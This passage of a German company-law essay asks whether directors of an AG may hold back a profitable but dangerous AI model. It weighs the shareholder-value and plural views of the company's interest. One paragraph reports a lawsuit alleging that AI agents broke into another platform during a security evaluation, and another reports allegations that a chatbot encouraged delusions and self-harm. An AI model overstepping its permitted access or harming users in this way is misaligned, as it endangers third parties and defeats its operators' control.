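# Whether the "company's interest" of a German stock corporation can include AI safety or the good of humanity

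## How a German stock corporation is run and what binds its directors

Directors of a German stock corporation must serve the company's interest (Unternehmensinteresse) in every business decision. Whether they may hold back a profitable AI model because it might endanger people unconnected with the company depends on what that interest includes. Neither the legislature nor the courts have defined it, and German lawyers have argued over its content for about a century. No German court appears to have ruled on whether it can include AI safety or the good of humanity, so any answer is an inference from older disputes about donations, climate policy and the interests of employees.

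The Stock Corporation Act (Aktiengesetz, AktG) of 1965 governs the German stock corporation (Aktiengesellschaft, AG). This section begins with how power is divided inside the AG, because the legal status of a goal like AI safety matters most when one of the company's bodies wants to pursue it and another does not.

### Who runs the company

An AG has three bodies. The management board (Vorstand) runs the business and represents the company in contracts and in court. The supervisory board (Aufsichtsrat) appoints the management board and monitors it. The shareholders act through the general meeting (Hauptversammlung), which elects the shareholders' representatives on the supervisory board, decides how to use the profits and can amend the articles (Satzung), the company's founding document.

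The management board does not take orders from the supervisory board or the shareholders' meeting. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, contrasts this with the GmbH, the German limited liability company, whose shareholders can give the managers binding instructions. In an AG, even a shareholder with 60 per cent of the votes cannot order the board to release the AI model, unless the company has signed a control agreement that puts it under a parent's direction.

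The supervisory board cannot order a release either, but it can veto certain transactions that require its prior consent. Either the articles or the supervisory board itself specifies these transactions. The supervisory board could therefore include the release of powerful models and then refuse consent. The management board may take such a refusal to the general meeting, which can override it with three quarters of the votes cast.

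The supervisory board and shareholders have more control over who sits on the management board than over what it decides. Under section 84 of the Act (Justice Ministry's English translation, on juris), the supervisory board appoints members of the management board for up to five years. It can dismiss them early only for grave cause, such as a gross breach of duty, inability to manage, or a vote of no confidence by the general meeting. The vote does not count if the shareholders' grounds are manifestly irrelevant, but that would be hard to say of anger over a shelved product that would have made money. Shareholders who dislike a cautious board can therefore press for its removal only indirectly, because the supervisory board may dismiss members after such a vote but does not have to.

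Shareholders can remove the supervisory board members they elected with three quarters of the votes cast, unless the articles require more. They do not choose the employee representatives, who hold a third of the seats in companies with more than 500 employees in Germany and half in those with more than 2,000. Where employees hold half, the chair has a second vote to break ties. A European company (Societas Europaea, SE) with its seat in Germany follows largely the same rules, but it can choose to have a single board and negotiates its employee seats separately.

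*Liability of Managing Directors*, an English-language account of the German rules, explains that directors owe their duties to the company itself, which is mainly responsible for enforcing them. The supervisory board acts for the company in claims against members of the management board, and the management board does so in claims against members of the supervisory board. Neither board may ignore such claims. Krause (2023), in *Was liegt im Interesse der Gesellschaft?*, cites the ARAG/Garmenbeck judgment of 1997, in which the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, BGH) held that the supervisory board must as a rule pursue the company's claims for damages. It may drop a claim only where the company's own interests in doing so outweigh, or nearly match, the reasons for suing, and sparing a colleague with a good record does not count as such an interest.

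Shareholders can bring the company's claim under section 148, but only if a court first admits the suit. The court must refuse if overriding reasons of the company's good weigh against it. Creditors can also bring the claim when the company cannot pay them, but in most cases only after a gross breach of duty. People whom an AI model might harm cannot enforce the directors' duty to serve the company's interest, though they may have claims against the company under other law.

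### The rules of conduct

Section 76(1) requires the management board to manage the company on its own responsibility, which makes the board independent of instructions. It does not specify an aim for managing the company. The 1937 statute referred to the common good, but the legislature left that reference out in 1965 and did not replace it.

Section 93(1) sets the standard of care, that of a prudent and conscientious manager. Directors owe the company both care and loyalty, like anyone who looks after other people's property, as FAU's *Aktien- und GmbH-Recht* (2026), lecture notes from Erlangen, put it. The second sentence of the same subsection contains the business judgment rule. A director commits no breach if three conditions hold:

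- The decision was an entrepreneurial one, meaning that the law left the board a real choice.
- The director could reasonably assume that the information behind it was adequate.
- The director could reasonably assume that the decision was for the good of the company.

A decision that meets these conditions stays lawful even if it proves to be an expensive mistake. For the AI company, the last condition is the difficult one. The information requirement is manageable. The board would want test results, an estimate of the revenue the company is giving up, and some account of how likely and how bad the feared harm would be.

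According to the legislature's official explanation when it introduced the rule in 2005, which Krause quotes, an act is "in any case" for the good of the company when it serves long-term earning power and competitiveness. "In any case" marks this as a sufficient condition, so other things might also be good for the company, though the explanation names none. The condition is also broad because, as Krause observes, a great deal can be economically good in the long run. A board clearly meets it by holding back an AI model because an accident would bring lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of customers. The explanation gives much less support to a board that expects the harm to fall entirely on strangers and never affect the company's accounts.

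Under section 93(2), directors who breach their duties must compensate the company for the resulting damage. They are jointly and severally liable, so the company can demand the full sum from any one of them. If the parties dispute whether a director took due care, the director has to prove it. A director who does not meet the conditions of the business judgment rule loses its safe harbour and must justify the decision on its merits, but has not automatically breached a duty. Any insurance the company takes out for a director must leave the director to pay at least 10 per cent of the damage, up to a cap of at least one and a half times fixed annual salary. Claims expire after ten years in listed companies and after five in others.

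Under section 93(4), a lawful resolution of the general meeting removes this liability if the board's action rests on it, but the supervisory board's consent does not. A management board that wants certainty about its AI model could therefore put the question to the shareholders before it acts. Relief is harder to get afterwards, because the company can waive its claim only after three years, with the general meeting's approval, and not if shareholders with a tenth of the capital object.

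Section 116 applies the same standard, including the business judgment rule, to the supervisory board. Its members need a defensible view of the company's interest when they veto a release, as the management board does when it proposes one.

Under section 82(2), members of the management board must also respect the restrictions that the articles, the supervisory board, the general meeting and the boards' rules of procedure place on their authority, within the bounds of the Act. These restrictions apply only within the company, because under section 82(1) nobody can restrict the board's power to represent the company to outsiders. A licence that the board grants in breach of the articles will therefore normally bind the company, but the directors are answerable to the company for the breach.

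The other limit is the duty of legality. Directors must ensure that the company obeys binding law, even where a breach would be profitable. The business judgment rule does not protect them here, because the law leaves them no choice. ILF Frankfurt's *Vorstandshaftung im Rechtsvergleich*, a comparative presentation on directors' liability, contains a proposal under which a duty the company owes to outsiders would no longer always be a duty the board owes to the company. The proposal follows the rule for public officials, from whom the state can recover only for intent or gross negligence. Under the existing duty, the board must hold the AI model back if a statute forbids its release, whatever the company's interest, so the hard question arises only when the release would be legal.

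### A binding standard that the courts have not defined

German lawyers have several terms for what directors must serve. Section 93(1) uses the phrase "zum Wohle der Gesellschaft", or "for the good of the company" (gesetze.legal, *§ 93 AktG*), which the ministry's translators translated as "in the best interests of the company". Courts also refer to the interest of the company (Gesellschaftsinteresse) and the interest of the enterprise (Unternehmensinteresse).

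In theory, the choice between "company" and "enterprise" could matter a good deal. Lingnau and Willenbacher (2014), in *Leitmaximen legitimierter Unternehmensführung*, criticise writers for using the terms interchangeably and try to distinguish them. They define the company as the shareholders as a body, and the enterprise as the business the company owns, in which employees, creditors and others also have a stake. On that reading, a duty to the enterprise is wider than a duty to the company.

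The case law gives little support for a sharp distinction between the "interest of the company" and the "interest of the enterprise". Fleischer (2018), in *Unternehmensinteresse und intérêt social*, traces the wording through the decisions. In 1923 the Reichsgericht, Germany's supreme court at the time, used "interest of the company" and "good of the company" to stop majority shareholders from pursuing selfish ends. The Federal Court of Justice introduced the interest of the enterprise in its Bayer judgment of 1975, on the duty of supervisory board members to keep secrets. It held that this interest binds the shareholders' and the employees' representatives alike, and that it will often but not always match the interests of the groups they represent. In later cases on the issue of new shares, the court first used "interest of the company" and then used both terms in a single judgment, which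 suggests that it did not attach great importance to the difference.

In Mannesmann, a criminal case about bonuses for departing managers, the BGH (2005) called the company's interest a binding guideline for business decisions. It did not define the term, and Fleischer finds that the courts have always avoided doing so. But Lingnau and Willenbacher point out that the judges referred to a passage in a leading commentary on the Act that lists shareholders, employees and the public as the holders of the interests that meet in the company. This is some evidence that the court does not equate the company's interest with that of its shareholders. A reference to a commentary is weak evidence for anything more, particularly when the case did not depend on the public's interests.

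The silence seems to be deliberate. Fleischer cites Henze, a former federal judge, who explained in 2000 that the court does not dwell on abstract concepts but looks at once at whose interests a measure affects. He included the interests of shareholders, above all the minority, and of creditors, but also those of employees and the public, with weights that vary from case to case. This method suits disputes in which the affected people can be named, but it is less clear how it would work for a measure that affects everyone.

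The German Corporate Governance Code (DCGK), a set of recommendations that listed companies must follow or explain why they do not, comes closest to an official definition of the company's interest. Its preamble describes that interest as the continued existence of the enterprise and its sustainable creation of value, taking into account the shareholders, the workforce and other groups connected with the enterprise. The Code is not law, and Fleischer reports doubts about whether the commission that writes it had the authority to settle what the company's interest is. Even if it had, the groups connected with the enterprise do not obviously include strangers whom a product might endanger.

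### Three questions and four views

Krause describes the company's interest as a set of circles, with what directors must do at the centre, what they should do around it, and what they may do on the outside. The distinction is useful because arguments about the common good often shift from one circle to another. For the AI model, what directors must do, should do and may do are therefore three separate questions.

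1. May the directors weigh the safety of outsiders at all, or do they breach their duty by letting it influence them?
2. Must they weigh it, so that a board that ignored the danger would be in breach?
3. May they let it prevail at a net cost, when they expect the company to end up poorer even in the long run?

A yes to one of these questions does not settle the next. The official explanation of the business judgment rule shows that directors may consider safety where it benefits the company financially, but not whether they may do so at a net cost. The Mannesmann judgment suggests that they may not. According to Deiters (2006), in *Organuntreue durch Spenden und prospektiv kompensationslose Anerkennung*, the court counted it among the self-evident duties of loyalty of supervisory board members to refrain from any measure that is certain to cause the company a financial loss. Whether revenue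 forgone by not releasing a product is such a loss is debatable, since the board gives away nothing the company already has.

AI safety raises a further difficulty because it is an abstract goal, with no identifiable group of beneficiaries who have ties to the company. Cleaner air around a factory benefits neighbours, and a safer assembly line benefits employees. But a decision not to release a dangerous model may benefit people anywhere who have never dealt with the company, including people not yet born.

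German company lawyers hold four main views on what place such goals can have. On the shareholder view, shareholders' long-term interest has priority, and directors may pursue other goals mainly as a means to it. On the plural view, the company's interest combines the interests of shareholders, employees and the public without a fixed ranking, so directors may serve the common good for its own sake. On a more demanding view, directors must weigh the common good, and some of its supporters want to write that duty into the Act. Others would leave the choice to the shareholders, who can put such a goal into the articles and so decide whether to bear its cost.

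## The view that the company's interest is the shareholders' long-term interest

On the shareholder view, a board that holds back a profitable AI model needs a reason related to the shareholders' investment. Fleischer, who supports this view, says that in its usual, moderate version, shareholders' interests carry more weight in principle when interests conflict, but the board still takes the others into account. He lists Zöllner and the commentators Seibt and Weber among the lawyers who hold this version. In 2018 he saw it gaining ground on the older doctrine, which ranks no group above another.

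On the strict version of this view, directors must maximise returns and may do nothing else. According to *Der Gemeinsinn der juristischen Person*, an essay on whether companies can have a sense of public duty, hardly anyone states this version except to argue against it. Krause writes that it was never respectable and is now regarded as outdated. One reason is that nobody can reliably measure what a company gains from a crèche or a quieter factory, so a strict rule would forbid both. The long-term view also takes in people other than shareholders, because a board aiming at lasting growth has to consider everyone with a stake in the company (Fink and Oswald 2025, *Reform des Aktienrechts*).

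The moderate formula leaves open how strong the shareholders' priority is. If their interest prevails in every conflict, the board may never accept a net loss to protect strangers. If it only carries more weight, a grave enough danger to strangers could outweigh a small loss of profit, and the moderate version would start to resemble the plural view. Grigoleit, another commentator on the Act, tests public-minded spending by whether the company can expect to profit from it, which fits the stricter reading.

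### The shareholder-value turn of the 1990s

The modern form of the view came to Germany from the United States. In the 1990s lawyers with an interest in economics, Mülbert among them, began to stress the special position of those who put up the capital. As Fleischer recounts, they drew on the American theory of the company as a nexus of contracts, a set of agreements among investors, employees, suppliers and customers. They also wanted a more reliable guide for boards than the concept of the company's interest, which Zöllner later condemned as an ideology that hides the real situation.

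The nexus theory does not by itself lead to the shareholder view. Employees and customers also have contracts with the company, and according to *Der Gemeinsinn der juristischen Person*, the theory allows for their interests as well. The theory also never prevailed in the courts or the legal literature.

In 1998, the Corporate Control and Transparency Act (KonTraG) made it easier for companies to buy back their own shares and to pay managers in stock options. Mülbert and Fleischer both read this as support for shareholder value, and in 2004 the Federal Court of Justice referred to the "steering effect" of pay oriented towards shareholder value. In his doctoral thesis, *Die Normierung der Unternehmensziele der Aktiengesellschaft im Lichte der Nachhaltigkeit*, Haubold argues that lawyers misread the reform, and that the legislature mainly wanted to adapt the Stock Corporation Act to international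 capital markets and make German companies more competitive. He still prefers what English-speaking lawyers call enlightened shareholder value, which is close to the moderate version of the view.

A passage by Seibert, an official who worked on the reform, supports this reading of the history. Fleischer quotes him as saying that the reform used higher share value as a means of making companies stronger for the good of the whole, including stakeholders, and not as an end in itself. If that is right, the 1998 Act is evidence that the legislature thought profit-seeking companies were good for the country, but poor evidence that boards may not consider anything else.

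The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 turned opinion against shareholder value, which critics blamed for short-term thinking. In 2009 the legislature required listed companies to align board pay with sustainable development, and the commission responsible for the Code added stakeholders to its description of the company's interest. Many commentators still supported the moderate version of shareholder value.

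### The case for putting shareholders first

Supporters argue that a board that serves outsiders does so, as Fink and Oswald put it, at someone else's expense, and needs some authority for that. They use an image that other lawyers coined when discussing the Mannesmann judgment, that a director is the steward of the estate and not its lord. The image does not quite fit an AG, where the money belongs to the company and the shareholders cannot give the directors orders. Supporters can answer that the board's independence lets it choose the means but not the end. The Supreme Court of Michigan drew this distinction in Dodge v. Ford (1919), which lawyers still cite for the shareholder view. It held that directors may choose how to pursue profit for the stockholders but may not replace that aim with another.

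As steward, the board must pursue the company purpose (Gesellschaftszweck), the ultimate aim for which the shareholders joined together. Shareholders may choose a charitable purpose, but hardly any do, and Fink and Oswald call profit the undisputed normal purpose of an AG. Anyone who buys an ordinary share can therefore expect the board to pursue profit. Grigoleit connects this expectation with limited liability. Creditors can reach only the company's assets, so a board that gives up earnings also reduces the assets they rely on.

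Grigoleit and Weber argue that profit suits shareholders as a common goal precisely because their values differ. One shareholder may want to fund a hospital, another to support a political party and a third to retire early. If the board maximises what they receive, each can spend their share on their own aim, and nobody has to pay for a cause the board has chosen.

This is a good argument about donations, because a shareholder can donate a dividend as effectively as the board could have donated the money. It is weaker when the company's product is dangerous. A shareholder who cares about AI safety cannot use the dividend to undo the release of a model, and preventing the harm inside the company may cost far less than repairing it outside. The argument would have to assume that shareholders can use their dividends to achieve whatever the board declined to do.

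On the shareholder view, the public's claims are a matter for elected legislators. Fink and Oswald trace this argument to the American economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in the *New York Times Magazine* in 1970 that an executive who spends shareholders' money on social aims is in effect levying a tax and deciding how to use it. In a 2022 article in the German company-law journal ZGR, the constitutional judge Stephan Harbarth objects that a right to serve the common good gives boards the power to define that good and distribute its benefits, although nobody elected them to do either. He does not reject the right altogether, however, and Fink and Oswald cite him among those who accept it.

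The state makes companies serve the public by taxing their profits, and it can impose duties that boards must obey whatever the cost. Legislation also applies to every kind of business. If only the AG had to serve the common good, founders could avoid that duty by choosing another legal form.

For AI safety, this argument is stronger when legislators have already dealt with the danger. A board that goes much further than the European Union's AI Act of 2024 on a risk the Act regulates is second-guessing a democratic compromise, but there is no such compromise to respect if no legislature has considered the risk. Fink and Oswald, who name the ethical use of technology among the concerns a board may face, expect conflicts with the profit aim to remain even as European rules take shape. A supporter of the shareholder view could tell the board to campaign for a law, and Fink and Oswald mention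 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a manager who has called for stricter rules. But passing a law takes time, and a board that holds back a product is not distributing anybody's money.

*Der Gemeinsinn der juristischen Person* also argues from the difference between controlling a company from outside and from within. Labour law controls the company from outside to protect employees, as product liability and consumer law do for customers and permits do for neighbours. Shareholders have capital-market law, but in daily business they depend mainly on the articles and company law. So a board does not neglect other groups merely because it does not count their interests separately. In 1883 an English judge, Lord Bowen, could reject payments to the dismissed workers of a railway company in liquidation by saying that charity "has no business to sit at boards of directors". Today German works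 councils can enforce redundancy plans, and the board has to include the cost when it calculates whether a closure pays.

That argument depends on how good the outside protection is. It works for a dismissed worker in Germany, but much less well for someone harmed by a new kind of AI accident in a country with weak courts, and not at all for people who have not been born yet.

The last argument is that forgoing profit makes capital more expensive. If investors know that a company will forgo profit, they expect lower earnings and pay less for its shares, so it must issue more of them to raise the same sum. Grigoleit adds that lenders demand higher interest. This would quickly affect an AI developer that needs money for computing power. However, Fink and Oswald also describe the opposite effect. Investors dislike companies that depart from the Code, which recommends attention to social and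 environmental matters, so departing from it also raises the cost of capital over time. Whether a safety commitment raises or lowers the cost of capital therefore depends on who the investors are.

Fink and Oswald find the case plausible but do not accept it as current law. Article 14(2) of the Basic Law, the German constitution, says that property also entails duties to the public, and they derive from this a right to weigh public concerns at the expense of profit.

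### AI safety as a means to profit

This view allows a board to spend heavily on AI safety if the company can expect to benefit. According to Fink and Oswald, following Grigoleit, spending on a public concern is compatible with the profit aim if its expected value for the company is positive at the time of the decision. To find the expected value, the board multiplies each possible result by its probability and adds up the products. For a safety measure, it compares the cost, including any revenue the company gives up, with the losses it expects to avoid and any gains.

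In the simplest case, a measure costs *C* and lowers the probability of a loss *L* by *p*. It passes if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. *L* is the company's own loss, so harm to other people from an accident counts only to the extent that the company ends up paying for it.

The test applies at the time of the decision, so a measure that passes remains proper even if the feared accident would never have happened. Courts would not normally redo the board's calculation, since the business judgment rule protects a reasonable and informed belief that the decision serves the company. According to Krause, the Federal Court of Justice used similar language in its Schloss Eller judgment, referring in passing to measures from which a board can reasonably expect long-term advantages.

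A safety failure harms the company most directly through liability. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, after Florida had sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It points to what it calls industry-leading protections for different age groups.

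California followed on November 16 with a suit over a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026).

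These suits are good evidence that a board may treat safety failures as a financial risk, because legal defence costs money whatever the outcome, and a German company that sells its models in the United States could face the same plaintiffs. The Californian suit is the more relevant one because it arises from an attack on another business, not from harm to OpenAI's own users. Harm to outsiders can therefore sometimes become a financial risk for the company that caused it, if a public authority sues. However, the suits rest on allegations and are a poor guide to how much a developer will finally have to pay, and OpenAI is not an AG.

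A board may also spend money now to make regulation less likely, since a legislature may respond to a serious accident by requiring tests or licences or by halting sales. But competitors share the benefit, and an accident at another developer can provoke the same law however careful the company is. The company can therefore count only how much its own spending lowers the chance of such a law.

Fink and Oswald rely most on reputation. They think it aligns the interests of shareholders and stakeholders so widely that the dispute between the two camps seldom matters in practice. Companies sometimes make this connection openly. When German businesses set up a foundation to compensate people whom the Nazi state had used as forced labourers, some of the money came from DaimlerChrysler's marketing budget, according to *Der Gemeinsinn der juristischen Person*. Fink and Oswald expect reputation to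 have less effect on companies that do not sell to consumers, or when people in their main markets care little about the issue.

An AI company's business customers may still care about safety. A bank or hospital that builds a model into its own service is responsible for the model's mistakes, and might pay more for a model that makes fewer. Safety is then part of the product's quality, so pursuing it is consistent with even the strict version of the shareholder view.

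Of the ways AI safety spending might serve shareholders' long-term interest, recruitment has the oldest legal authority. In Evans v. Brunner, Mond & Co., an English case from 1921, the directors of a chemical company wanted to give £100,000 to universities for scientific research. A shareholder objected that the money might go to astronomy, that any benefit was too remote and that competitors might profit. The court allowed the gift because trained scientists were scarce and the gift would improve the company's chance of hiring some. English precedents do not bind German courts, but the reasoning would easily apply to an AI company that funds safety research to attract researchers who care about it.

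### Where the commercial reasons end

Suppose an AI model makes fraud slightly easier for criminals worldwide. The total damage may be enormous, but no victim can show that this particular model made the difference, and newspapers have nothing specific to report. The developer itself loses almost nothing. Economists call such costs externalities, and Krause points out that companies have long been able to shift the costs of using up natural resources onto the public, including future generations. Reporting duties, public pressure and lawsuits bring some of these costs back to the company. On the shareholder view, the board has no independent reason to consider the costs that remain with the public.

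The reputation argument also fails when the company keeps its good deed quiet. Fink and Oswald note that a good deed earns goodwill only if the company talks about it, and that publicity may not suit everyone involved. This could be an obstacle in AI safety. A board that withholds a model because tests showed how it could help someone build a weapon may not want to describe the danger in public. Investors then see that a product is missing but not why. The board can still point to the liability it avoided, but if the risk of liability was small, the decision fails the test of shareholders' long-term interest, even though it would have passed if publicised.

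Catastrophes cause the greatest difficulty, because a company cannot lose more than everything it has, and its shareholders cannot lose more than their investment. Once an accident is bad enough to bankrupt the developer, *L* stops growing, so a disaster that kills a billion people counts the same as one that kills a million. If a disaster left nobody to bring a claim, there would be no liability, and *L* would include only the loss of the business itself.

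The case for the profit aim depends on giving the board only the aim that all shareholders share as investors and leaving out their personal interests. This excludes even their interest in staying alive, which surely matters more to some of them than the dividend. If that interest counted, it is hard to see why their wishes about the climate or animal welfare should not, and the board would again have to choose between values.

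A supporter of the shareholder view can accept all this and say that dealing with such dangers is the job of governments. Under this view, a board could still prevent most accidents that threaten the company's business, and it would risk breaching its duty of care if it ignored an obvious one. But the view gives the board no reason to give up expected profit to protect people whose losses the company will never bear.

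### The objection that the long term permits almost anything

The main objection is that the shareholder view may permit too much. Krause observes that the link between a good deed and long-term profit is often indirect and soon looks arbitrary or contrived. If a board can justify nearly any safety measure by mentioning trust, talent or future regulation, supporters of the view have no clearer standard than the one they criticise. Among economists, Schmidt and Maßmann (1999), in *Drei Mißverständnisse zum Thema "Shareholder Value"*, list the belief that it is clear how to put shareholder value into practice as one of three common misunderstandings.

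Dodge v. Ford shows how easily the same decision can be presented as serving either the public or the shareholders' long-term interest. Henry Ford stopped the special dividends and planned to cut the price of a car from $440 to $360. He said he was doing this to benefit workers and buyers. The court sided with the Dodge brothers, who held a tenth of the shares. *Der Gemeinsinn der juristischen Person* adds facts missing from the judgment. The brothers were planning their own car factory, the dividends would have helped pay for it, and cheaper Fords would have made it harder for them to enter the market. Ford therefore had an excellent commercial reason for both decisions, but he could not admit it without exposing himself to prosecution under antitrust law.

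Supporters can reply that the objection applies to how courts enforce the standard, not to what it requires of directors. Courts give boards wide latitude, and would have to under any standard, because judges are poor at predicting business results. Under the shareholder view, a conscientious director must still identify a measure's benefit to the company, estimate it honestly, and drop the measure if there is none, even if a court would tolerate it. The plural view offers no comparable guidance when interests conflict. Supporters also suspect that a vaguer standard would mainly protect directors from being held to account.

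The reply is convincing for ordinary decisions, where a board has figures on past accidents, sales or staff turnover, but less so for the AI model. Nobody has a record of how often powerful models cause disasters, so the probability *p* is largely a matter of judgement, and a small change in it can reverse the result. A board can therefore choose an estimate that justifies either holding the model back or releasing it, and the elasticity gives as much room to directors who don't care about AI safety as to those who do.

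## The view that directors may serve the common good for its own sake

On the plural view, the board of an AI company may hold back a model solely because the model endangers strangers. It may do so even if it expects the company to earn less as a result, in the long run as well as now.

Several standard commentaries on the Stock Corporation Act take this view, including those by Koch, Spindler, Kort, and Mertens and Cahn, as does the company lawyer Hopt. Habersack's *Gemeinwohlbindung und Unternehmensrecht* (2020) supplied the main statutory argument for it. In another 2020 essay, quoted in Bachmann's *Zielsetzung und Governance von Unternehmen im Lichte der Klimaverantwortung* (2023), Habersack writes that the company's interest has always been flexible enough to let the board promote the common good.

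### Weighing without a fixed ranking

Without a fixed ranking, the law does not settle in advance which interest takes priority, but this does not make all interests equal. Suppose that releasing the model now would earn the company €50 million more than releasing it after a year of safety tests, and that nothing later makes up the difference. On the stricter reading of the shareholder view, the board has to release it now. On the plural view, either decision can be lawful. The board would consider how grave the danger is, how easily the company can bear the loss, and how a delay would affect the staff.

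The plural view deals better with catastrophes than a calculation that counts only the company's own losses, because it counts harm to strangers for its own sake. It also lets directors record their real reason. If a board worries about strangers but has to write "reputation" in the minutes, the supervisory board has nothing useful to check.

Critics reply that a director who serves two interests is accountable for neither. Bachmann lists this among the main arguments for putting shareholders first, along with the claim that shareholders bear the greatest economic risk. If several interests count, a board can defend almost any decision by naming the one it served. Public concerns also conflict with each other. Fink and Oswald mention nuclear power, where protecting the climate conflicts with other environmental aims. An AI developer would face a similar conflict if it considered publishing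 a model's internal parameters, because this would help outside researchers find faults but would also help criminals remove the safeguards.

Lawyers have not found a formula that resolves such conflicts. In *Aktuelle Regulierungsfragen der Sustainable Corporate Governance*, an expert opinion for the charity Oxfam, Mittwoch favours a plural reading of the company's interest. But she concedes that the intense debate of the late 1970s and early 1980s produced many theories of that interest and no concrete programme for directors.

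Supporters can answer that directors routinely make judgements without a formula, for instance when they choose between a dividend this year and a factory that may pay off in fifteen years. They can add that the long-term shareholder view leaves directors nearly as much discretion. Both points are true, but the board can compare the dividend and the factory in money, while it has no common unit for comparing €50 million with a small chance of a disaster.

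Fleischer recounts a 1962 dispute at Volkswagen that suggests who decides how much weight the common good gets. The 1937 statute, with its instruction to serve the common good, was still in force. The economics minister, Ludwig Erhard, had just appealed on television for restraint on wages and prices when Volkswagen's chief executive, Heinz Nordhoff, raised the prices of three models by 10 per cent. Erhard objected in the name of the common good. He also spoke for a large shareholder, since the federal government owned a fifth of the company and had two seats on its supervisory board. Nordhoff cited business needs and kept the increase. No court ruled, so the dispute is not a precedent, but it fits the plural view well, under which the board decides what weight the common good deserves and a minister who disagrees has to persuade the board or change the law.

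### Why shareholders cannot give the board orders

Habersack starts from section 76(1), which makes the management board independent of the shareholders. If the board's only task were to serve them, the obvious rule would be to let them instruct it. According to Fink and Oswald, Habersack infers from this independence that the standard for directors has a social side, and that the board need not look after the shareholders' interests alone.

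A French case of 1965 shows what such shielding can protect. Fruehauf-France, which was two-thirds owned by an American parent, had a large order for lorry trailers. When it emerged that the customer meant to resell them to China, which the United States was boycotting, the parent's representatives on the board pushed through a cancellation. Three French directors resigned and went to court. The Paris Court of Appeal confirmed the appointment of a temporary administrator, because the cancellation could ruin the company's finances and cost more than 600 people their jobs. Fleischer quotes the German lawyer Werner Flume, who thought that under German law the management board would have to perform the contract whatever the majority shareholder wanted, because it must decide solely by the interest of the enterprise. However, the case supports independence from the majority shareholder more than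 it supports sacrificing the company's profits, since the order was good for Fruehauf-France as well as for its workers.

The shielding argument has a weakness, because the board's independence can have other purposes. Thousands of shareholders who buy and sell every day cannot run a business, so the board has to. A board that takes no orders can also protect the minority from a selfish majority. A guardian who manages a child's inheritance takes no orders from the child, but must still act only for the child.

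Supporters can reply that the law specifies whom a guardian must serve, whereas section 76(1) does not specify whom directors must serve. Some also point to the Takeover Act, which requires the boards of a company facing a bid to act in that company's interest. Fink and Oswald hesitate to generalise from such a specific rule, but they think it shows that the law is at least open to interests other than the shareholders'.

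Habersack's argument is therefore good evidence against the claim that the Act commits the board to shareholders alone, but weaker evidence that the public's interests count. The legislature might have had only creditors, employees or minority shareholders in mind, and these groups do not include strangers whom an AI model might harm. Supporters need a further source to include the public, and some find it in the constitution.

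### Property and the public good

Article 14(1) of the Basic Law protects property, and the Federal Constitutional Court held in its Feldmühle decision of 1962 that this includes shares. Article 14(2) adds: "Property entails obligations. Its use shall also serve the public good." The question is whether these two sentences affect how lawyers should read the Stock Corporation Act. Nobody thinks they would allow a court to order an AG to give money away.

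The method comes from the Constitutional Court's Lüth ruling of 1958. Erich Lüth, a Hamburg official, had called for a boycott of a film by a director who had made antisemitic propaganda under the Nazis, and a civil court had forbidden the call as contrary to good morals. The Constitutional Court overturned that judgment because the civil court had given too little weight to freedom of expression. Basic rights primarily bind the state, but they also establish an order of values, and civil judges must interpret private law in light of those values. Lawyers call this indirect effect, because the constitution affects private people through the interpretation of private law rather than by imposing duties on them directly.

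According to Fink and Oswald, the court expected this influence mainly in two kinds of private law. One consists of open-ended clauses that judge conduct by standards from outside the law, such as "good morals". The other consists of mandatory rules that the parties cannot change, because such rules resemble public law. Both descriptions fit the duties of directors:

- The Act measures them against a prudent and conscientious manager and the good of the company, and defines neither.
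- Under section 23(5), the articles may depart from the Act only where it expressly allows this.
- The shareholders cannot freely waive the directors' liability, as the three-year wait in section 93(4) shows.

On this view, a court that has to decide what "the good of the company" means should choose a reading that allows directors to serve the public good.

The Co-determination ruling of 1979 adds a reason for applying this to companies. The Constitutional Court rejected a challenge to the 1976 Act that gives employees half the supervisory board seats in large companies, and held that the social obligation of property reaches further the more the property's use affects other people. A decision by the board of a large company can change the lives of thousands of employees or neighbours, whereas the use of an owner-occupied flat affects few outsiders. The court also held that the legislature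 may balance private and public benefit through the internal organisation of companies, and need not rely on prohibitions and permits.

Most writers today reject the argument from Article 14(2). They say the clause is directed only at the legislature, which has to decide what owners owe the public. The critics include Fleischer and Haubold, who favour the shareholder view, but also Habersack. Supporters of a right to serve the common good therefore disagree about its source.

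Fink and Oswald answer that the objection confuses direct with indirect effect. Article 14(2) does not bind directors directly, but the Lüth ruling established that constitutional values matter in private law even where they bind only the state. Fink and Oswald see no reason to make an exception for this clause. Harbarth also bases the board's right on Article 14(2), despite his democratic misgivings.

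Another objection is that the obligation falls on the owner, and the owner of a share is the shareholder. On this reading, the clause might oblige shareholders to use their dividends or votes responsibly, but it would not apply to the board. In reply, Fink and Oswald rely on the Co-determination ruling, in which the court described the separation of ownership and management as typical of shares as a form of property. Shareholders have handed over the use of the company's assets to the board, so the obligation must pass to the board as well, because otherwise nobody would be under it.

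This reply is convincing up to a point, but Lüth supports the argument about Article 14(2) less directly than Fink and Oswald suggest. In that case, the civil court had neglected a right that Lüth held, freedom of expression. Article 14(2) limits a right and doesn't grant one, so a stranger endangered by an AI model could not invoke it as Lüth invoked his freedom. No court appears to have used the clause to widen what directors may do.

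The Co-determination ruling can also be cited for the other side. After the 1976 Act, Raiser, Schilling and others argued that the legislature had written the plural view into law. Wiedemann replied that the Act had confirmed the aim of profit, because the chair's second vote lets the shareholders' side prevail in a tie. Fleischer notes that the Constitutional Court attached great importance to the shareholders' final say when it upheld the Act. Haubold adds that the Act supports including at most two interests, those of capital and labour, and not those of the public. The ruling is strong authority that the legislature may oblige companies to serve wider interests, but much weaker authority that a board may do so on its own initiative.

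### Obeying the law at a loss

The third argument starts from the board's undisputed duty to obey the law even when breaking it would be profitable. Suppose the AI company could save €10 million by skipping a legally required safety test, and expects fines and lost business of no more than €2 million. Skipping the test would make the company at least €8 million richer, but the board would breach its duty to the company by doing so.

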